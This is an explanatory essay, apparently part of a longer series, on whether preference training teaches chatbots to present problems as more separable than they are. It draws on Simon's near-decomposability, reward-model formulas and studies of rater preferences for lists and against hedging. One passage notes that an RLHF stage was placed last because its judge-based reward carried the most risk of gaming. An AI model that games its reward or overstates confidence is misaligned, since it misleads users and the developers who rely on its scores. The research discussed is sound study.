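# Do preference-trained models learn to make problems seem more neatly decomposable than they are?

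## Separable problems and preference training

Preference training is a late stage in building a chatbot, in which developers adjust a language model to produce answers that people, or other models standing in for people, choose over alternatives. Chatbots trained this way often answer open questions with headings, numbered lists and labelled categories. This raises the question of whether the training affects content as well as style, by teaching models to present the parts of a problem as more independent, distinct or complete than they are.

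Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot why rents in her city have risen so fast. A typical answer would list five numbered causes: restrictive zoning, high building costs, population growth, investors buying homes, and interest rates. Each has a bold label and two sentences of explanation, and each may be true. But zoning matters much more in a growing city than in one that nobody moves to. Interest rates affect both building costs and investor demand, and investors buy partly because rents are already rising. A five-item list has no obvious place for these interactions, so the tenant could reasonably conclude that her city has five separate problems and can deal with them one at a time.

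Everyone agrees that chatbots write such lists, but there is disagreement about whether the training rewards the tidy split for its own sake, and whether the split makes the answer wrong or merely short. One view is that every explanation simplifies, and five separate causes are easier to remember than an account of how they interact. The other is that those interactions may be exactly what the tenant needed to know. Deciding between these views requires some account of when a problem can actually be divided into separate parts.

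### When a problem comes apart

The standard account is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon described a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that it is not easy to infer the behaviour of the whole from the parts and their laws. He observed that such systems often come in levels, as cells form tissues and tissues form organs. A system is near-decomposable when its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them.

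Simon's example is a building whose outer walls insulate it perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions that hardly insulate at all divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has its own temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within a room have the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon put the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles into a matrix. With the cubicles grouped by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds a small value ε.

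In any system with such a matrix, each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each group depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough. Whether a system counts as nearly decomposable therefore depends on how small an ε one requires and on the time scale. A change in zoning and a rise in interest rates might affect rents almost separately over six months, but not at all separately over ten years.

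Problems take far less work to solve when their parts can be solved separately. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar with no clues would have to try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about fifty tries per dial, or five hundred in all. Ten separate instructions, one per dial, are the ideal answer to how to open the faulty safe, but they are useless for a working one because no dial gives any sign of being right until all ten are.

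Simon also saw that an outline can show the relations among its main headings and within each heading, but not those between subparts of different headings. Such detail, he wrote, "has no place in the outline and is likely to be lost". That loss is small in a near-decomposable system. Simon thought most of the world was like this, and he used the term "empty world hypothesis" for the idea that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. He left open how far the world is hierarchic and how far it only appears so because we fail to understand the parts that aren't. He noted that people seem to hold knowledge in outline form anyway. When asked to draw a face, for example, they sketch the contour first, then the eyes and mouth, then the lashes.

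The ecologist Simon Levin (Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*) still considers the paper required reading on complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Its application to society is less secure. The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that Herbert Simon's view of social complexity is significantly incomplete, because he held to hierarchies and near-decomposable systems as late as 1996 and did not take up the theory of complex adaptive systems. Simon himself had allowed one large exception in economics. Consumption connects strongly to most other parts of an economy, so the matrix of an economy needs special treatment. People ask chatbots many questions about social matters such as rents, schools and crime, where the use of near-decomposability is disputed.

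In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) went further and described problems that have no correct division. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science and engineering. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, because the description already depends on what one thinks should be done. They argued that a society with many values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. A policy therefore cannot be simply correct or false, and it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions without severe qualifications.

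High rents fit the description. Someone who blames a shortage of homes will divide the problem differently from someone who blames low wages. Simon's building, by contrast, has one right grouping of cubicles, and anyone with enough thermometers can find it. An answer that presents five causes of a wicked problem as the definitive list claims too much, whichever five it names. Wicked problems are also awkward test material, because without an agreed division it is hard to show that a model's division is wrong. A clean test needs a case in which someone knows how the parts interact.

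### An interaction in numbers

For example, a field might yield 2 tonnes of grain untreated, 2.5 with fertiliser, 3 with extra water and 6 with both.

| Yield in tonnes | No extra water | Extra water |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 2 | 3 |
| Fertiliser | 2.5 | 6 |

Fertiliser alone adds 0.5 tonnes and water alone adds 1. The separate gains sum to 1.5, but the two treatments together add 4. The missing 2.5 tonnes belong to neither treatment. Statisticians call this an interaction, which the textbook chapter *ANOVA with Interaction* defines as a difference between the levels of one factor that is not the same at every level of the other. Here fertiliser is worth 0.5 tonnes on dry ground and 3 on watered ground. With *F* and *W* equal to 1 when the farmer applies fertiliser or water and 0 otherwise, the whole table fits into one line:

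$$\text{yield} = 2 + 0.5F + 1W + 2.5FW$$

The last term is the interaction, and no list of separate contributions can replace it. If two contributions add up to the joint gain, at least one of them must be wrong for that treatment used alone. For example, averaging over the two orders in which the farmer could add the treatments gives fertiliser 1.75 tonnes and water 2.25, which sum to the joint gain of 4. But this implies that fertiliser alone would bring the field to 3.75 tonnes, when the true figure is 2.5.

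The figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar in agronomy. *Factorial Designs*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example in which nitrogen raises yield from 3,000 to 3,200 under low irrigation and from 3,500 to 4,500 under high irrigation. Nitrogen helps more under high irrigation because plants need water to absorb it.

If the field given both fertiliser and water had yielded 3.6 tonnes instead of 6, the interaction would have been only 0.1 tonnes, and "fertiliser adds half a tonne, water adds one" would have been good advice. How misleading a list of separate effects is therefore depends on the size of the interactions it omits. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly as causes are added. Five causes of high rent form ten pairs, each of which might interact. If Simon's empty world hypothesis is roughly right, most of these ten interactions are negligible, and a good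 answer would name the two or three that matter.

### Layout, division and overstated separability

The tenant's answer has three properties that are easy to confuse. Its *layout* is the visible marks of structure, such as numbers, headings and bold type. Its *division* is the split of the subject into separate items, which a writer can make with or without those marks. It may also show *overstated separability*, the only one of the three that is an error about the world, which means presenting the parts as more independent, distinct or complete than they are.

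An answer can have the first two without the third. Here is a bulleted answer about the field:

- Fertiliser alone adds half a tonne.
- Water alone adds one tonne.
- Both together add four tonnes, because the plants cannot take up the nitrogen without water.

Nothing in it is misleading. By contrast, the following sentence has no bullets or headings, but it misstates the fertiliser's effect by 2.5 tonnes: "Fertiliser adds half a tonne and water adds a whole one, so a farmer who can afford only one should start with water and add fertiliser later for a further half tonne."

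The error can take more than one form. The sentence about the field is wrong about *independence*. The tenant's list would overstate how *distinct* the causes are if it counted "investors buying homes" and "cheap credit" separately when the investors were buying with the cheap credit. It would overstate *completeness* if it were presented as the full set but left out a collapse in public housebuilding.

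Deployed models already divide text into separate points without formatting it as a list. In one system prompt for its model Claude, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, Anthropic ruled out bullets in most prose and had the model write lists in natural language instead, on the pattern "some things include: x, y, and z". This removes the bullets but keeps the division into points. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, complained that two later Claude models "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. This is one user's impression, with no counts to support it, but a tally of bullets would miss the pattern he describes.

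*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that newer models, asked for a plain list of 50 items, sometimes sort them unasked into groups, such as five themed categories of ten. In one case, a model grouped names for fictional cities this way, and when it later had to choose between names, it consistently favoured some of its own categories over others. This is evidence that models tend to divide material into categories, but it doesn't show whether they misdescribe problems that have a real structure, because invented city names have no such structure to distort.

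### From a choice to a trained model

The usual form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, the method arose for problems that are hard to specify. No one can write a formula for a good answer to the tenant's question, but most people can read two answers and say which they like better.

Preference training uses a rater's judgement of two answers to the same prompt. The rater picks one, sometimes on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers generally reduce to a simple choice before training. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. If neither of two answers about rent mentions how the causes interact, the rater cannot reward mentioning it.

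The choices then serve to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Most developers link scores to choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt *x* and answers *A* and *B* with scores *r*, the probability that a rater chooses *A* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

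where σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training consists of adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible under the formula.

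A reward model can turn a mild majority preference for lists into a fixed bonus. Raters might compare a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of an answer that are as similar as possible except that one uses bullets. If they chose the bulleted version 60 per cent of the time, a reward model that fitted their choices exactly would score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

Sun, Shen and Ton recount that the formula has been used since the 1950s to rate players and predict results in board games and sports, and they ask what justifies applying it to reward models. Unlike a chess game, a choice between two answers has no agreed rules that determine a winner. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert collects substantial doubts: preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can run in a circle, with *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*, which no set of scores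 can reproduce.

Lambert's most relevant doubt here is that a reward model compresses many features, including honesty, tone, length and format, into one number. The record of a choice does not include the reason for it. If one rater picks a bulleted answer because it is more accurate and another picks it because it is easier to scan, their choices look the same in the data.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* calls the reward model a proxy objective, and training on it can also reinforce answers that it scores highly by mistake. Lambert's chapter on data lists formatting habits among the biases that can pass from preference data to the final model, though he considers them easier to detect and reduce than flattery.

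Chatbots now go through other kinds of reinforcement learning besides preference training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage pipeline at Amazon. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers and use a consistent output format. Next come stages for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use, many of them with rewards that a program can check.

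RLHF is the last training stage and shapes open-ended quality where no hard verifier exists. The team placed it last because its reward, a judge's verdict on an open-ended objective, carried the most serious risk of gaming, and starting late shortens the model's exposure to that reward. The stage raised the model's win rate from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs. The tenant's question belongs to this stage because no program can test whether five causes of high rent overlap, the way one can test whether code runs.

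### What a yes would require

For preference-trained models to have learned to make problems seem more decomposable than they are, each link in a chain has to hold:

1. Raters choose the more neatly divided answer even where the division does not suit the problem.
2. The reward model scores such answers higher, with the same indifference to the problem.
3. Training against that score makes the model divide more than it did before.
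4. The extra division brings misstatement with it, so that the answer omits or denies interactions that a less divided answer would have conveyed.
5. Readers take the parts to be as separate as they look, and perhaps become more confident as well.

The first two links are deliberately worded to require more than raters' measurable preference for lists. If raters preferred lists for packing a suitcase and connected prose for the causes of high rent, a good reward model would learn the difference, and training would produce a chatbot that formats sensibly. The preference is harmful only if it carries over to problems whose parts depend on each other.

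The direction of the third link is also uncertain. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays of about 1,000 words on ten topics from two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one before and one after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Markdown features, the symbols for headings, bullets and bold, fell from 28 in the raw model's essays to 5 in the assistant's. The sample is small, and the assistant version had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It does show that such training doesn't always add formatting.

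A second warning comes from *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), which examined a Llama model trained with a reward model to reason before answering. Before that training, the model tended to plan an answer as a hierarchy of sections and subsections with a checklist. Afterwards, it more often went back over its plan and cross-referenced points made elsewhere. These observations concern the model's planning rather than its finished answers, but Simon thought outlines tend to lose this kind of cross-reference.

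The answer to the title question depends mostly on the fourth link, because the first three could all hold and the answer could still be no. A model might learn to put everything into bullets and still state every important interaction inside them. Testing the fourth link requires comparing the claims in answers, ideally in counterfactual pairs that differ in the division but draw on the same available facts.

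Preference training could also cause the same harm without affecting layout. Raters may prefer "water adds a tonne" to "it depends on the fertiliser", whether the answer is written in prose or bullets. Training would then directly reward answers that overstate separability, and a study that counted bullets could find no change even as the answers got worse.

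## What human raters choose

Several large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers are public, so researchers can check whether raters favour neatly divided answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues searched seven such collections for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

The collections differ in who chooses and what they choose between. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. For PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers recruited people to hold conversations that touched on their values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four candidate answers to each question, under instructions to make them express different values. In HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic,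 raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another collection treats upvotes on Reddit comments as choices, and the remaining two are PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

### How the study finds preferences

Earlier studies of preference data usually tested a hypothesis chosen in advance, such as that raters like long or flattering answers. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could also find features nobody had thought to test.

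The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but not in a form a person can read. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from a set of 32 features for each dataset, using about four of them for an average pair of answers.

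To name each feature, a language model then reads five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks match the feature's values more closely than chance would explain.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to raters' choices with a logistic regression:

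$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the value of the feature for a pair of answers, *ℓ* is the difference in their word counts, and σ is the same S-shaped function that links scores to choices in a reward model. The γ*ℓ* term controls for length, because long answers tend to win and also tend to contain more of everything, including bullets. With *ℓ* in the equation, β describes how the feature relates to choices between answers of the same length. Each feature has its own regression.

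The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, but kept doubtful cases. On a maths problem, a rater may just choose the right answer, and embeddings are unlikely to capture which answer is right. The tenant's question about rents would pass this filter, but so would a request for a packing list or a birthday poem. The results are therefore averages over open questions of all kinds, including many whose parts do not interact.

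### The preference for lists

Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) raised an answer's win rate on LMArena. With length held constant, the more formatted of two answers won about 59.5 per cent of the time, 19 points more than the less formatted one.

Raters preferred bullets much more strongly in the Community Alignment dataset. They chose a bulleted answer over one in paragraphs about 74 per cent of the time, a gap of 48 percentage points and the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. A reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score the bulleted answer about 1.05 higher. Raters also disliked drafts in plain prose where a formal outline or letter template was possible, by a gap of 35 percentage points.

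Some estimates showed a preference for answers without lists. On LMArena, answers without lists or multiple options gained 6 points, and on PRISM, a single high-level response without lists or step-by-step instructions gained 5. Estimates this small are uncertain, since only 7 of the 22 LMArena features and 13 of the 23 PRISM features had a statistically significant relation to raters' choices. Still, they are a reason not to assume that raters prefer lists for every kind of question.

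Movva and colleagues note that their method finds correlations and cannot establish what caused a choice. One of their results illustrates this. On Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75 per cent of the raters placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. These answers probably lost points because they raised sustainability where it was irrelevant. Someone who wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, for example, got advice to rent or buy second-hand.

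A similar explanation could partly account for the 48-point penalty for paragraphs. On the same dataset, answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lost 25 points. If those answers tended to be written in paragraphs, some of the apparent dislike of paragraphs was a dislike of the reflections, and controlling for length would not correct for this. The cause may not matter much for preference training, however, because a model can learn to produce a feature that merely accompanies what raters want.

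### The LMArena regressions

The researchers behind LMArena had a different reason to measure formatting. They publish a ranking of models, and a model might climb it through attractive presentation alone. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter* added style to the Bradley–Terry formula that produces the ranking:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot Z)$$

Each model has a strength β. *Z* holds the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ coefficients weight these differences. The regression estimates strengths and style effects together, so a model's strength no longer includes credit for stylistic features such as length.

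LMSYS divides each difference between two answers by their total, (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), and then normalises the result so that the coefficients are comparable. Before normalising, the difference between 12 list items and 8 is 0.2, and the difference between 6 and 2 is 0.5. The difference between a list of any length and no list is 1.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too*, repeated the exercise with emojis and tone as additional features. The coefficients from both years were:

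| Feature | August 2024, formatting only | August 2024, formatting and length | April 2025, with emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Of the features measured, length has the largest effect on raters' choices. Suppose two equally strong models give answers that match in everything except lists, where one answer is a single unit ahead. With a coefficient of 0.031, that answer wins σ(0.031), or 50.8 per cent of the time, which is about eight more wins per thousand votes than an even split. If the one-unit lead is in length instead, the answer wins 56.2 per cent of the time.

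When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the list coefficient was 0.111, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.8 per cent. Controlling for length reduced the coefficient by nearly three quarters. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so without that control the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length.

Controlling for length may also remove some of the effect being measured. An answer that splits the causes of high rent into five items, with two sentences on each, is longer than one that only names two causes. If raters prefer the longer answer because it covers more items, the coefficient on length includes part of that preference, and these regressions cannot separate it from a preference for length itself.

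Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th in LMSYS's rankings when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. Chen and colleagues found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Both analyses are observational, and LMSYS proposed randomised trials to measure the causal effects of length and Markdown.

### Why the estimates differ so much

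The 19 points that Movva and colleagues found correspond to about 0.38 on the scale of the LMSYS coefficients, or twelve times the coefficient for lists. Both studies used votes from LMArena, so most of the difference must come from what they measured and how.

The 19-point figure and the LMSYS coefficients are in different units. The 19-point figure comes from pairs in which one answer is distinctly more formatted than the other, and it excludes pairs in which the feature is absent. An LMSYS coefficient describes a single step along a scale, averaged over all votes.

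Headings, lists and bold type also tend to occur together. Movva and colleagues' feature combines all three, while LMSYS estimates the effect of each with the other two and length held constant. On the LMSYS estimates, an answer one unit ahead on all three would have a combined lead of 0.074 and win 51.8 per cent of the time. Without holding length constant, the combined lead would be 0.211 and the win rate 55.3 per cent, which is much closer to 59.5 per cent but still 4.2 points below it.

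The questions differ too. LMSYS kept maths and coding in its overall ranking. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary economics paper, Caoui (2025) found that about 21 per cent of English-language LMArena votes were in those two categories. A rater who can see that only one of two programs works has little reason to care about bullet points, so removing such questions leaves those where presentation can matter more.

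The remaining difference is that LMSYS controls for model identity by estimating a separate strength for each model, while Movva and colleagues do not. If better models also format more, some of the 19 points reflect model quality rather than formatting. The LMSYS method can underestimate the effect of formatting. A model that uses bullets in nearly every answer has few answers without them for comparison, so the regression may attribute the benefit of its bullets to its general strength. The true effect on LMArena probably lies between the two estimates.

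Caoui's results are close to the LMSYS ones. He also gave each model its own effect, and he let preferences vary between users and prompts. His coefficients were about 0.05 for numbered lists and 0.03 for bulleted lists, but the bulleted-list estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

A personal blog analysis by Liu (2026) found an effect in the other direction. Liu used about 98,000 votes from a 2025 release of LMArena data and tried to predict winners from eleven style features, without any information about what the answers said. Word count was by far the best predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Bullet count had a slightly negative coefficient, so among answers otherwise alike in style, the one with more bullets was slightly less likely to win.

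Movva and colleagues' LMArena sample includes the same release, so raters' preferences need not have changed between the two studies. Liu's coefficient measures the effect of extra bullets when word count, bold text, headers and paragraphs are held constant, and the remaining effect may be small. Another possibility is that answers already had enough bullets. In Caoui's data, the average number of bulleted items per answer rose from 5 in the summer of 2024 to 14.5 in the spring and summer of 2025. When both answers are full of bullets, a few more may only make one of them harder to read.

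Liu also looked separately at votes between models with nearly equal overall win rates. In these votes, the weight of word count fell by 76 per cent, while paragraph structure and bullets became more important. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, the style features ranked them correctly 58.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models is too strong. The pattern could still help explain the strong result on Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers and raters therefore could not choose based on differences in model quality.

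### Raters who prefer prose

On average, raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. The dataset records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate preference for each person. They assumed that these preferences follow a bell curve, which for paragraphs over lists had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Raters differed much less on every other feature, with the next largest standard deviation at 0.22. The preference for lists or paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender.

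LMArena users seem to be more evenly split on bulleted lists. Caoui estimated a mean preference of 0.028 for them, with a spread of 0.248 between users. If tastes follow a bell curve, about 45 per cent of users would prefer fewer bullets, other things being equal. The estimates are imprecise, so the true share could easily be somewhat different, but the small average clearly does not mean that everyone is indifferent. He also found that tastes in formatting and tone differed more between people than between prompts, whereas people largely agreed on the value of a model's knowledge and ability.

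*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found more extreme disagreement. It ranked models separately for each of 115 active LMArena users, using two methods. With Elo ratings, the system used in chess, individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the correlation was only 0.04.

Noise may explain much of this result, so it does not show that individual tastes are almost unrelated to the average. Some of these users had cast as few as 25 votes, far too few to rank 20 models reliably. Two rankings based on different sets of 25 votes from the same person might not agree well either. The two methods also gave very different results on the same votes, which suggests that noise had a large effect.

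A single reward model trained on everyone's choices tends to follow the majority. If 82 per cent of raters prefer lists, the other 18 per cent will get lists too, unless the developer personalises the format.

### Whether raters penalise "it depends"

A taste for lists would do little harm if raters also rewarded answers that explain how the parts affect each other. Such an answer might tell the tenant that looser zoning would slow rents in a growing city but do little in a shrinking one. None of these studies measured this kind of statement directly. The nearest evidence concerns hedging, and it varies between datasets. Movva and colleagues report the following effects:

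| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| LMArena | Cautious and noncommittal, with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
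| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

PRISM's raters often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They preferred substantive answers in a neutral tone, so they disliked both answers that took a side and answers that avoided the question. On HH-RLHF, raters probably just wanted help where help was possible. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on those choices could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

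Most of these penalties are for answers that withhold something, which is different from describing an interaction. In the field example, "I'm not sure how much water adds" admits ignorance, while "water adds one tonne without fertiliser and 3.5 with it" is as definite as "water adds one tonne" and more accurate. A rater could dislike the admission of ignorance and still be happy with the conditional statement.

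The Community Alignment feature comes closest to conditional statements of this kind, and it made almost no difference to raters' choices. One rater even cited it as a reason for choosing an answer. The question was apparently how well someone needs to know a language for work. The chosen answer recommended an intermediate level for most jobs and a higher one for senior or research posts, and the rater complained that a rival answer was "too strict". However, this feature concerns how advice depends on the person asking. An answer could adapt to the tenant's budget and still treat zoning and interest rates as unrelated.

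Caoui's measure has the same limitation, because his "tentative" category includes both "I don't know" and milder phrases such as "this might help" and does not separate their effects. Compared with a neutral tone, a tentative tone had a coefficient of −0.215, which lowers an answer's chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal neutral answer to about 45 per cent. Assertive answers also did worse than neutral ones, but only slightly, at −0.048.

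In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference data to find where chatbots' overconfident language comes from. They identified training on human feedback as a key contributor and found that human annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

They also tested how people respond to such expressions. Twenty-five participants saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90 per cent of the time when it expressed certainty, and chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time when it expressed doubt. A plain opening such as "The answer is" had almost the same effect as an expression of certainty. The items in a typical list of causes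 are plain statements like this, so readers may take them as confident claims even if the list includes no expressions of certainty.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how tone affects raters' ability to notice errors. They instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers and another marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

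Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive. Their instruction to answer cautiously also told the model to sound unfamiliar with the topic, which is a much bigger change than adding a qualification such as "it depends on the fertiliser".

There is good evidence from several datasets that raters penalise evasion and expressed doubt, but no comparable evidence that they penalise a confident account of how two causes interact. A model could still learn to avoid such accounts too, because evasions and accurate explanations both often begin with "it depends".

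### Whether lists simply serve raters better

Raters may choose lists because lists help them, and some say so. One Community Alignment rater chose an answer about a cycling route because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". A list suits a cycling route very well because the stops come one after another. Another rater, who wanted a plot outline, chose the most structured answer because an outline should have structure.

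Caoui's results support this reply. Bold text, tables and lists increased an answer's appeal most on requests for information and practical guidance, while tables in writing tasks helped little or even reduced it. If raters wanted structure for its own sake, the effect would probably be more uniform. Raters who can tell when a table is useful might also recognize an unhelpful numbered list.

Movva and colleagues' data are weak evidence in the other direction. Adding the question and its interactions with the answers slightly improved their predictions of raters' choices. The chance of ranking a randomly chosen pair of outcomes correctly, the same measure as in Liu's analysis, rose from 0.717 with the answers alone to 0.726. If the value of a feature depended heavily on the question, one might expect a larger improvement. But an answer usually reveals what the question was, so the embeddings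 of the answers may already have contained most of this information.

Neither study sorted questions by how strongly the parts of the subject interact, which is what matters most here. "Practical guidance" could include both packing a suitcase and dealing with a landlord who keeps raising the rent, and an average over the two cannot show whether raters want lists for both. The reply is therefore plausible for a large share of questions, but it is untested for those whose parts interact strongly, which are the ones that would settle the question.

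Helping someone read is also different from helping them understand. The cyclist mentions both, and for a route they are nearly the same. But a list of the causes of high rent can be easy to read without helping the reader understand why rent is high.

### What a choice leaves out

A rater chooses soon after reading, usually without acting on the answer. The tenant would find out whether her list was any good only when she tried to predict what a new zoning law would do to her rent, after her vote was already in the data.

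Zhou and colleagues measured whether people benefit from an AI's answers. In a longer version of their game, participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and saw the result after each of 50 rounds. In one condition, the AI gave five wrong answers with great confidence during the first 20 rounds. Participants in this condition scored lower, even in later rounds, when the AI's confidence again matched its accuracy. Ordinary preference votes aren't scored this way, so a rater who is repeatedly misled may never find out.

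Raters also find some faults much easier to see than others. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error and another group rate overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered them much less. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, probably because checking a fact takes more work.

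An omitted interaction is even harder to notice than a factual error, which a suspicious rater can look up. The rater has to know about the link between interest rates and investors already to see that a list of causes leaves it out, and people who know that are less likely to ask the question. None of the ten error types covers such omissions, so the tenant's five causes could pass every check if they were all true, relevant, fluent and consistent.

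Adding an eleventh type, such as "treats connected causes as separate", might not be enough. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. These answers were no less factual than the others, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Their overall impression of a bad answer apparently influenced their judgement of specific faults. Similarly, raters who find an answer well organised might be less likely to mark it down for a missing connection.

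Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its answers differ, from those raters actually express. None of the features they list for the seven datasets describes whether an answer explains how causes affect each other. Their list of 32 features per dataset could have missed this one, since it favours common differences. Or the models that wrote the answers may rarely have differed in this respect. In that case, raters have hardly ever had the chance to choose between a tidy list and an equally good answer that explains the connections.

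## What reward models learn from those choices

Raters' choices influence a chatbot only through the reward model trained on them. That model might reproduce the raters' preference for lists at its true strength, exaggerate it, or add a preference they never had. To tell these apart, researchers need both people and reward models to judge pairs of answers that differ only in layout.

### Rewriting an answer twice

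Comparing a reward model's average score for answers with lists and answers without them can give a misleading measure of its preference for lists. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos will then give negative reviews lower scores on average, even if sentiment doesn't affect its scores. Similarly, if better chatbots write more lists, answers with lists may score higher because they are better in other ways, which is the same problem as in the LMArena votes.

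What they want to know is the average treatment effect, which is the change in score from adding a feature and leaving everything else alone:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score, *X* is a prompt, *Y*(1) is an answer with the feature, and *Y*(0) is the same answer without it. Datasets rarely contain both answers in a counterfactual pair, so a language model usually has to write the missing one. But language models also change things other than the feature. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos too.

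To fix this, the researchers rewrite each answer twice. When they measure the effect of a list, they have the language model turn a prose answer into a list and then turn that list back into prose. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. The model has corrected typos in both, so the effect of the corrections cancels out.

This method for isolating one feature works under two assumptions. The first is that rewriting makes the same unintended changes in both directions. A language model that dropped the word "because" whenever it made a list and added it whenever it made a paragraph would break this assumption. The second is that the unintended changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has a list.

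### People and reward models on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to test five features common in chatbots' answers: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, flattery and vagueness. It used 100 questions for each feature, and GPT-4o wrote the answers and both rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

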